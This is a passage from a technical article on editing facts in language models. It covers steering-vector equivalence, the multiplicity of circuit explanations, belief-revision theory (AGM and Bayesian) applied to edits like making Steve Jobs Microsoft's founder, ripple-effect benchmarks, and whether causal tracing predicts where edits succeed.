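The algebra is correct, but it needs a nonzero $v_0$, and there may not be one. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that $J$ has about 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 2,000 to 8,000 columns, one for each entry of $h$. A matrix with many more rows than columns can easily have only the zero vector in its null space, and they acknowledge that the rank can reach the full hidden dimension. They rely instead on the effective rank, which ignores small singular values. But a direction with a small singular value still changes the logits slightly,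 and a large enough step along it could change them a lot. The Jacobian also varies from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt to have no effect on any of them.

LayerNorm creates one exact null direction. If each layer subtracts the mean before using the residual stream vector, adding the same number to every entry of that vector has no effect. The two models in the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

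Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably, rather than measuring the null space of the Jacobian. They found 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. They acknowledge that they have not verified that the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore. The sample size may also explain part of the result. If each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 directions, however many the model uses.

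The experiments on behaviour don't depend on this estimate. For five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), the researchers added random vectors at right angles to $v$ and steered the models on 100 new prompts. Automatic classifiers scored the outputs for each trait. Cohen's $d$ expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, and the researchers counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The average $d$ across the traits was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

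So the trait scores don't uniquely identify $v$. But the test may have been weak, because each random vector had length 1 while $v$ kept the length that averaging gave it. Some results also exceeded the researchers' threshold. With 50 random directions per trait, the average $d$ for sentiment was 0.265 in Llama and 0.291 in Qwen. In a test of different kinds of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

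They also compared $v$ with a second vector, the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two was −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, yet their effects differed by a $d$ of only 0.19. The comparison had no unsteered baseline, so this small difference could mean that both vectors strongly changed the sentiment of the output, which would be striking, or that neither did much.

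The paper's measurements of the logits are the best reason for caution. Here the added orthogonal vector was as long as $v$. If the two steering vectors were equivalent, adding it should barely have moved the logits:

| Model and trait | Distance moved when $v$ is added to the unsteered model | Further distance moved when the orthogonal vector is added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
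| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |

In Qwen, the supposedly neutral vector moved the logits about as far as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that adding the orthogonal vector to $v$ changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. But replacing $v$ is a bigger step. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so step size alone would give a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's ratios, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to this, though Llama's are lower. The experiments support equivalence as judged by trait classifiers, which is much weaker than equivalence of the full outputs. Testing a model edit only by whether the answer is "Steve Jobs" has the same limitation.

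Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a more exact account of what behaviour determines, at least for the last internal vector. A language model compares this vector, $f(x)$, with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

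Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every input and token, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space. Then their final vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map, $f(x)=Af'(x)$. We can therefore learn a good deal about the final representation from behaviour, but the theorem doesn't extend to earlier layers.

Even this guarantee requires the two models' output distributions to match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their final vectors. In their construction, both models are almost certain of the same answer to each input, but they arrange the alternatives differently. One model might place its vector for a question closer to the token "Gates" than to "banana", while the other does the opposite. If both tokens have almost no probability, this difference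 barely affects the divergence. The researchers also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that greater width can reduce the problem in practice.

### Many explanations of one network

Locate-then-edit methods depend on explanations of how a model recalls facts, and these explanations may not be unique even when the weights are fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

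They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement their steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Counting only minimal matches, to leave out redundant versions, they found 159 perfect ones, with some for each algorithm. This kind of intervention is a stricter test than observing outputs, but it still didn't settle which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

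As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts don't carry over directly to language models. XOR has only four basic inputs, so it is an easy function to match, and many of the circuits may be variations on one another. Listing every circuit is impossible in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of a network bigger than the XOR one, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. The result can't be used to estimate the number in GPT-J, but it shows that finding one working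 circuit is weak evidence that it is the only one.

### Why internal differences matter

Differences between weights that compute the same function matter because models usually undergo further changes, and the same change can affect two equivalent models differently. Someone who only wants correct answers from a model that nobody will train or edit again can ignore these differences. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar, pragmatic view of explanations, in which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a network.

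The smallest example is a model with two weights that computes $f(x)=abx$. Setting $a=b=1$ gives the same function as $a=10$, $b=0.1$. Gradient descent adjusts $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$, so a small step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$. This sum is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second, so the same training step changes the second model's behaviour about fifty times as much. Some symmetries don't have this effect, such as reordering neurons, which only moves the same updates to different positions.

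The same editing rule can also produce different results in two networks that behaved identically before the edit. Suppose the network in the earlier example, whose row of weights is (1, 0), uses ReLU. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The keys for Microsoft and Amazon become (10, 2) and (10, 0), and the row becomes (0.1, 0). If an editor then makes the smallest change to the row that raises Microsoft's output to 5, Amazon's output rises from 1 to about 4.8, compared with 1.8 in the original network.

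In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of different sizes to fill in missing words in text from an artificial grammar. A larger transformer can compute the same function as a smaller one if its extra weights are set to zero or copied from the smaller model. Training the larger model could in principle have reached that setting, but it reached others. Reizinger and colleagues describe the study as a more direct experiment, in which a small transformer is embedded in a larger one without changing its function, and training the larger model then leads to a different solution with the same pre-training loss. They report a 10 percent difference in accuracy after fine-tuning on a new task.

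Models with more than 9 million parameters had almost the same loss, but their accuracy on a new task rose with size from 40.4 to 50.5 percent. Liu and colleagues measured this with a linear probe, which freezes the network and trains only a simple classifier on its internal vectors. Because the networks received no further training, the ten-point gain reflects how much the classifier could extract from their existing representations. The larger models also ended training in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

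A second comparison kept the architecture fixed. One group of 235-million-parameter transformers had ordinary training, and another had an extra objective designed to harm performance on later tasks. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206, respectively. On two tasks about the grammar's hidden structure, probes reached 89.9 and 49.2 percent with ordinary training, but 83.1 and 42.3 percent with the harmful objective. A hypothetical lookup table whose internal vectors were the correct probabilities had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but did worst on both tasks, at 71.2 and 39.7 percent. The trained models' losses were only nearly equal, so their functions may have differed slightly. Even so, models that predicted words almost equally well had representations that differed substantially in how useful they were for other tasks.

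Internal differences also limit what researchers can claim about an edit. They can use a prompt to test whether the model names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, but that answer doesn't establish that the model now represents him as the founder, because several mechanisms can produce it. Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly conclude that a steering vector that reliably makes text more formal need not be the model's representation of formality. The weaknesses in their proof don't undermine this point, because it requires only that more than one vector can pass the same behavioural test.

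Testing more prompts can rule out mechanisms that would produce different answers. When the remaining candidates produce the same answer to every prompt, researchers need other evidence, such as the effect of changing particular activations. Méloux and colleagues recommend combining several criteria and requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. When candidates differ only by an exact symmetry, researchers should describe what the symmetry leaves unchanged. For example, the entries of an attention head's value matrix depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but its product with the output matrix does not, so a claim about how the head transforms its input should refer to the product.

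## Deciding which other beliefs should change

An editor who wants a model to name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft must also decide how the model should answer related questions. In reality, Jobs co-founded Apple in 1976, while Bill Gates left Harvard to start Microsoft and ran it until 2000. Several alternative histories fit the edit. Jobs might have started Microsoft, handed it to Gates and gone on to Apple. The two men might have lived each other's lives. Or Jobs might have stayed at Microsoft and never started Apple.

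| Question | Jobs handed Microsoft to Gates | Jobs and Gates traded lives | Jobs stayed at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |
| Did Jobs co-found Apple? | Yes | No, Gates did | No |
| Which university did Gates attend? | Harvard | Reed College | Harvard |
| Who ran Microsoft in 1990? | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |

Whether the handover story changes the least depends on what counts as a change. It keeps Jobs's career at Apple but drops the belief that Microsoft's founder was still running the company in 1990.

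The edit doesn't even determine whether Gates is still a founder. Microsoft had two founders, Gates and Paul Allen, so a model could accept Jobs as a third. Replacing the object of the fact triple suggests that Gates is no longer a founder, but the sentence "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" doesn't imply this.

### Why logic does not choose

Leave Allen aside, and suppose someone holds three beliefs:

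- Gates was the only founder of Microsoft.
- The founder of Microsoft ran it in 1990.
- Gates ran Microsoft in 1990.

This person now learns that Jobs was the only founder, so they must give up the belief that Gates was. They can't keep both of the other beliefs, because together they imply that Gates was the founder. The person could keep "the founder ran it" and conclude that Jobs was in charge in 1990, keep "Gates ran it" and conclude that the founder was not in charge, or give up both and leave open who was. All three results are consistent, so logic does not rule out any of them.

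The standard multi-hop question involves the same kind of choice. Before an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may encode both that Microsoft's founder attended Harvard and that Jobs attended Reed College. When the question is where Microsoft's founder studied, the correct answer in the EVOKE benchmark is Reed College. This keeps Jobs's education fixed and drops the statement that Microsoft's founder attended Harvard, which is a sensible convention but does not follow from the edit.

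Philosophers and computer scientists study such choices as belief revision. The dominant theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that contains all its own logical consequences. Expansion, written $K+p$, adds a sentence $p$ and whatever follows from it. Revision, written $K\ast p$, also removes old beliefs where necessary to avoid a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), which its publisher revised in July 2026, lists six basic postulates for revision. Four of them matter most here:

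- *Success*: the revised set contains the new belief, $p\in K\ast p$.
- *Consistency*: the revised set is consistent, provided that $p$ is.
- *Inclusion*: revision adds nothing beyond what expansion would add, $K\ast p\subseteq K+p$.
- *Vacuity*: if $p$ does not contradict the old beliefs, revision is simply expansion, $K\ast p=K+p$.

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes minimal change as a central idea of AGM theory, meaning that an agent should alter its beliefs as little as possible to accommodate new information. When the new belief $p$ is compatible with the old beliefs $K$, the postulates determine a single result. When $p$ contradicts them, as in a counterfactual edit, Vacuity doesn't apply. Inclusion allows only beliefs that follow from $K$ and $p$ together, written $K+p$, but this excludes nothing because $K+p$ is inconsistent and in classical logic implies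 every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a rule that discards all old beliefs whenever a contradiction arises satisfies the postulates. A model edited to believe that Jobs founded Microsoft could therefore satisfy them by keeping only that belief and its logical consequences.

### Ranking the old beliefs

AGM therefore needs a way to choose which old beliefs to keep. It constructs a revision by first removing the negation of the new belief, an operation called contraction, and then adding the new belief:

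$$K\ast p=(K\div\neg p)+p$$

Contraction starts from the remainders, which are the largest subsets of the old beliefs that do not imply $\neg p$. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the beliefs they all share. The same procedure works on a short list of beliefs. In the Microsoft example, assuming that only one person ran the company at a time, the two remainders are "the founder ran it in 1990" and "Gates ran it in 1990". Selecting only the first gives Jobs as the head of the company, and selecting only the second gives Gates. Selecting both leaves the question open, because they have no belief in common.

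Gärdenfors proposed basing the choice on epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent should give them up. Laws of nature, for example, should usually rank above single facts because they explain more. Adam Grove gave an equivalent picture in terms of possible worlds. The worlds that fit the old beliefs lie at the centre, surrounded by spheres of increasingly dissimilar worlds, and the agent comes to believe whatever holds in all the nearest worlds where the new belief is true. Once the ranking is fixed, there is exactly one revised set of beliefs, but it may leave some questions open. If the nearest worlds include some where Gates ran Microsoft in 1990 and some where Jobs did, the agent has no belief about who did.

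An edit request contains no such ranking, and the model's current answers may not reveal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the belief about Ms. Smith independently, while Bob holds it only because he thinks she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Before the news, their beliefs about the party and Ms. Smith's vote were the same.

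Which other beliefs should change also depends on whether the old belief was mistaken or the world has changed. Logicians usually call a correction "revision" and a response to a change in the world "updating". If Boris Johnson has just replaced Theresa May as prime minister, the model should still answer "May" for 2018, but if it was wrong about her all along, that answer may have to change too. A fact triple has no date, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers often justify model editing by changes in the world, but counterfactual benchmarks such as CounterFact also rewrite facts about the past.

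The original AGM postulates do not specify how one revision should depend on earlier ones, which is a problem for repeated edits. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed additional rules in 1997. Under one of them, if a later input contradicts an earlier one, the result should be the same as if the agent had received only the later one. Editing Microsoft's founder to Jobs and then back to Gates should therefore restore every original belief, including the one about 1990. An editor could test a model for this, although theorists still disagree about how the ranking should change between revisions.

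### A Bayesian standard

AGM treats each sentence as simply believed or not, but many consequences of a new fact are only probable. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning, which handles degrees of belief, as the standard for editing. They describe twelve open problems, several of which concern what an edit leaves undetermined:

- **Background beliefs.** The same evidence can rationally lead to different conclusions. Suppose that every raven someone has seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. Learning that this object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple tells them almost nothing.
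- **Many possible worlds.** If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian or both something else. Denying a fact has a similar effect. A model that learns that the UK prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street has many other addresses to consider.
- **Missing context.** Edit requests rarely include a source or supporting evidence, so they do not indicate how strongly to believe the new fact.
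- **Uncertain entailment.** Even experts may disagree about what follows. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, how likely is it to be venomous?

Hase and colleagues created an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to have a setting with known answers. They defined five dependencies between relations. For example, a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely without guaranteeing any. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it from scratch. The model memorized more than 90 percent of the corpus's 100,000 true facts.

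The ideal agent learns from the same corpus by counting. Let $n_o$ be the number of times the corpus gives $o$ as the object for subject $s$ and relation $r$, $N$ the total for all objects, and $m$ the number of possible objects. Then

$$P(o\mid s,r)=\frac{n_o+1}{N+m}$$

The added 1 represents the agent's prior, as though it had already seen each possible object once. An edit counts as extra observations of the new object. The researchers used either 1,000 of these or the smallest number that raised its probability to at least 95 percent. To predict an occupation, the agent averages over the places where the person might have studied, $u$:

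$$P(\text{job}\mid s)=\sum_u P(\text{job}\mid u)\,P(u\mid s)$$

Suppose an edit changes the probabilities a model assigns to where a person studied, giving the new university 95 percent and leaving 5 percent on the old one. If 40 percent of the new university's alumni are politicians, compared with 10 percent of the old one's, the probability that the person is a politician is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.385.

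In one test, an edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. For the ideal agent, her most likely occupation then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but politician had a probability of only 27 percent. Training a model to answer "politician" with near certainty would therefore have been a mistake.

Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such test cases. They edited the model by fine-tuning its second MLP matrices with LoRA, a technique that restricts the change to a low-rank matrix, here of rank one. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the ideal agent's:

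| Question | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change the dependent fact, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| Another relation, another subject | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

The edits worked and barely affected other subjects, but when an edit required a new answer to a dependent question, the model almost never gave it. This suggests that the model mostly kept its old answers. If it had kept nearly all of them, and about 18 percent of edits required a new dependent answer, accuracy over all edits would have fallen by the observed 17 points.

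The model also failed to connect the edited fact with simple logical variants. After being edited with a sentence about where Coates had studied, it did not assign a high probability to that sentence followed by "is true". But it had handled negation, "and" and "or" poorly before the edit too, so the editing method was not the only cause. Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

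The ideal agent's answer is unique only because the researchers fixed its prior and its model of the data. Suppose there are ten possible occupations, and the corpus contains four alumni of a university, three of them politicians. If the prior adds one imaginary observation per occupation, the probability that another alumnus is a politician is 4/14, or 29 percent. If it adds a tenth of an observation each, the probability is 3.1/5, or 62 percent. The agent also treats each university separately, but Hase and colleagues suggest that a different model could share evidence between Harvard and Yale.

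The direction of the dependencies also matters. The agent computes where someone studied only from sentences about their education, so changing the person's occupation does not affect the result. A Bayesian who reasoned in both directions would think someone newly identified as an architect was more likely to have attended an architecture school. These choices could change many of the target probabilities, but a model that gives the old answer in nearly every case where the evidence favours a new one would probably still score poorly.

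### Ripple effects

An earlier benchmark used hand-written rules to decide what should change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, which contains 4,000 edits and six kinds of check. Applied to Microsoft, they would look roughly like this:

| Criterion | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which companies did Steve Jobs found? | The list now includes Microsoft |
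| Compositionality I | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College |
| Compositionality II | Who founded the company that makes Windows? | Steve Jobs |
| Subject aliasing | Who founded Microsoft Corporation? | Steve Jobs |
| Preservation | Who founded Microsoft, apart from Steve Jobs? | Bill Gates or Paul Allen |
| Relation specificity | Where is Microsoft's headquarters? | Redmond, as before |

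Under the preservation check, the new object is an addition, so Gates remains a founder. The other checks can be used with an edit that replaces him.

For each of 54 relations, the researchers listed the relations that depend on it. Changing someone's mother, for instance, should change their siblings, aunts and uncles. These lists in effect rank beliefs. If an edit gives one of two brothers a new mother, we could conclude that they are no longer brothers or that the other brother has the new mother too. By listing siblings as dependent on the mother, the benchmark favours the first conclusion.

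The tests covered only edits that had succeeded, and only questions whose supporting facts the model already knew. Methods that changed the weights had an average accuracy between 38 and 66 percent. Accuracy was at least 86.8 percent for aliases but varied widely for logical generalization. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects, which have more related facts to update.

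The rules alone can't explain the poor scores, because a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact scored much higher on the same tests. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this prompt beat ROME by 29 points on average. The errors also differed from those in the artificial world. In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5 percent of cases. It declined to answer in 45 percent and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest.

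These models are old, but later editing methods have not solved the problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the hardest category in the benchmark. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits to facts about popular subjects, and AlphaEdit scored 21 percent on logical generalization while MEMIT scored 18.8 percent. AlphaEdit preserved the subject's other relations in 59.7 percent of cases.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the facts that should change after an edit from those that should stay the same. Across five methods on GPT-J, edits on average made 62.5 percent of the required changes but also disrupted 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. A method that makes more of the required changes doesn't have to disrupt more of the other facts. GLAME, which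 uses a graph of related facts, made slightly more of the required changes than AlphaEdit (68.2 against 66.8 percent) and disrupted far fewer of the other facts (54.5 against 71.2 percent).

### Revising beliefs in context

Models can also revise their answers during a conversation, with no change to their weights. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios based on the AGM postulates and the rules for repeated revision. The models usually accepted the new information and remained consistent, but they often violated Inclusion and changed unrelated beliefs. If the benchmark applies Inclusion as AGM defines it, those violations are errors even without a ranking, because Inclusion only restricts revisions that involve no contradiction, and those revisions have only one correct result.

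Models did worse with repeated revisions. They kept information that the scenario had withdrawn and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, handled single revisions better than standard chat models, but their performance fell faster over several revisions. Much stronger models now exist, so these results may not apply to the best current ones.

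Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, examined the mistake of abandoning a conclusion just because one reason for it has been withdrawn, which is especially relevant to editing. In their simplest task, a model chose among three candidates. It was supposed to pick the candidate with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the priority. In half the cases, the candidate that lost priority also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

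Ten open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters all answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1 percent of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 percent of cases where it should stay the same. Letting them write a brief explanation before answering raised accuracy in the latter cases to 74.5 percent. The bias toward changing the answer did not appear on a task about tracking changing situations, where direct answers were slightly more accurate when the answer should stay the same.

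Removing Gates as the founder of Microsoft takes away one reason to think that he ran the company in 1990, but the model may have learned that he ran it from other text. The edit should not remove this belief just because it removes one reason for it.

### Writing a specification

An editor can settle many of these choices in a written specification before changing any weights. The editor should specify whether the new fact corrects an error or records a change in the world, and from what date. They should also specify whether the new object replaces the old one or is added to it, and which kinds of belief take priority.

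For the Microsoft edit, the editor might treat Jobs as a correction that replaces Gates but leaves Allen as a co-founder. Facts about named people and companies could then take priority over statements about "the founder of Microsoft". These decisions lead to three lists:

| Status | Question | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must change | Did Bill Gates found Microsoft? | No |
| Must change | Which university did the founder who replaced Gates attend? | Reed College |
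| Must change | Which companies did Steve Jobs found? | The list includes Microsoft |
| Must stay | Did Steve Jobs co-found Apple? | Yes |
| Must stay | Which university did Bill Gates attend? | Harvard |
| Must stay | Did Paul Allen co-found Microsoft? | Yes |
| Undecided | Who ran Microsoft in 1990? | Gates, Jobs or an expression of uncertainty |
| Undecided | Why did Gates leave Harvard? | Anything plausible except to found Microsoft |

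The priority rule would keep Gates in charge of Microsoft in 1990. The editor may not want to apply it here, because Gates got that position by founding the company. Marking who ran the company then as undecided prevents a benchmark from penalizing a reasonable answer. A tester can still reject an answer such as Jeff Bezos, which fits none of the accepted histories, and check that related answers agree. For example, a model that names Jobs as the head of Microsoft in 1990 should not also describe Gates as its chief executive that year.

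If a consequence is only probable, the editor can specify a range of probabilities and record the assumptions behind it. The lists can also guide later training. Questions outside the lists remain open because the edit text gives them zero probability.

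## Choosing where in the network to edit

A specification lists the answers an edited model should give, but many different weight changes could produce them. Editing methods reduce the number of possible changes by restricting them to part of the network, such as the second MLP matrix of layer 6 in GPT-J. They could just as easily use layer 9, so the choice of layer needs a reason. The most natural reason is that the model stores the old fact there.

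### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to find out where a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The model usually loses the right answer.
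3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but resets the vector at one token and one layer to its value from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect of that vector is the amount of probability that restoring it recovers for the right answer $o$:

$$\text{effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 percent. If restoring one vector brought it back to 60.1 percent, that vector's effect would be 60 percentage points. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries information about the answer. A single MLP adds little to the residual stream, so researchers often restore the outputs of five or ten neighbouring MLPs together, which makes the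 map less precise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average, and restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. ROME therefore edits a middle MLP at the subject's last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, used tracing to choose a range of layers to edit in GPT-J.

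Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, so even this theory did not identify a single layer to edit. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the subject's last token, and edits generalized best at layer 18.

The same region appears in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found it in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing is less reliable for choosing a particular layer within the region. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. They examined only a few prompts, but across those, tracing did not identify a single layer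 to edit.

### Tracing effects and edit success

If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally make their edits. The researchers edited each fact at layer 6, ROME's default, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability an edit achieves:

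$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*)-P_{\text{old}}(o^*)}{1-P_{\text{old}}(o^*)}$$

For example, raising the probability of "Steve Jobs" from 2 to 51 percent would score 50 percent. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

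The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R² = 0.947), while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing.

The last layer's failures probably account for much of the variation explained by layer choice, since scores were high at every other layer. The figure for layer choice therefore doesn't mean that the middle layers differ greatly from one another. On paraphrased prompts, layer choice explained only 27.9 percent of the variance in scores, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. Tracing's small contribution is therefore probably not just a result of near-perfect scores leaving little to explain.

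Hase and colleagues also considered that the model might spread each fact over so many layers that an edit always hits part of it, so they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points for these facts.

They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. The table shows the most that tracing added to the explained variance for any of four editing methods, with the Autonomous University of Madrid as the example:

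| Task | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model place the university in Sweden | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer from the corrupted run | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

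Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing and also aims to recover the right answer. On this task, tracing helped a little with fine-tuning but added only 0.3 points for ROME. Even then, Hase and colleagues advise ignoring the traces and always editing an early-to-middle layer.

GPT-J dates from 2021, and these experiments used short prompts about simple facts. But more recent work also found that an editor doesn't need to find a separate layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer scored 98.7 percent in GPT-2 XL and 100 percent in Gemma3-12B, while the best layer for each fact scored 100 percent in both. The gap was wider on a dataset of biographies, where Gemma scored 85.4 percent with the single layer and 93.0 percent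 with the best layer for each fact. The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models.

Layer choice still made a difference, though a much larger one in Gemma than in LLaMA2-7B. On zsRE questions, Datta and colleagues tested random layers against layers selected by comparing each layer's gradients for the old and new answers. In Gemma, edits succeeded in 95.4 percent of cases at the selected layer and 82.0 percent at random ones. In LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 96.3 and 95.8 percent.

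### Editing attention heads chosen at random

Hase and colleagues compared layers using existing editing methods, which may not find the best edit at each site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, addressed this by optimizing the edit separately for each site. They studied truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a single fact, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

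They began with an existing method that trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed steering vector to each head's output. This made the model more truthful, and it worked much better at those heads than at random sets of 16. By the usual reasoning, this result would be evidence that the model represents truthfulness in the selected heads.

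Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to favour true answers over false ones. At the selected heads, these edits worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers. But the edits often worked just as well at 16 random heads. The selected heads' earlier advantage came from how the fixed vectors were computed, which suited heads with accurate probes.

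Sixteen heads might provide enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so the researchers also tested 24 heads one at a time. Five were sufficient on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If truthfulness had a single location in the network, at most one of these heads could be it.

These edits involved more of the network than just the chosen heads. Each edit changed the model's vector only through those heads, but its strength could depend on the output of every head in the same layer. Editing the heads with accurate probes also raised multiple-choice scores slightly more than editing other heads did, so the heads with accurate probes may still have a special connection with truthfulness.

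### Changing a fact without finding it

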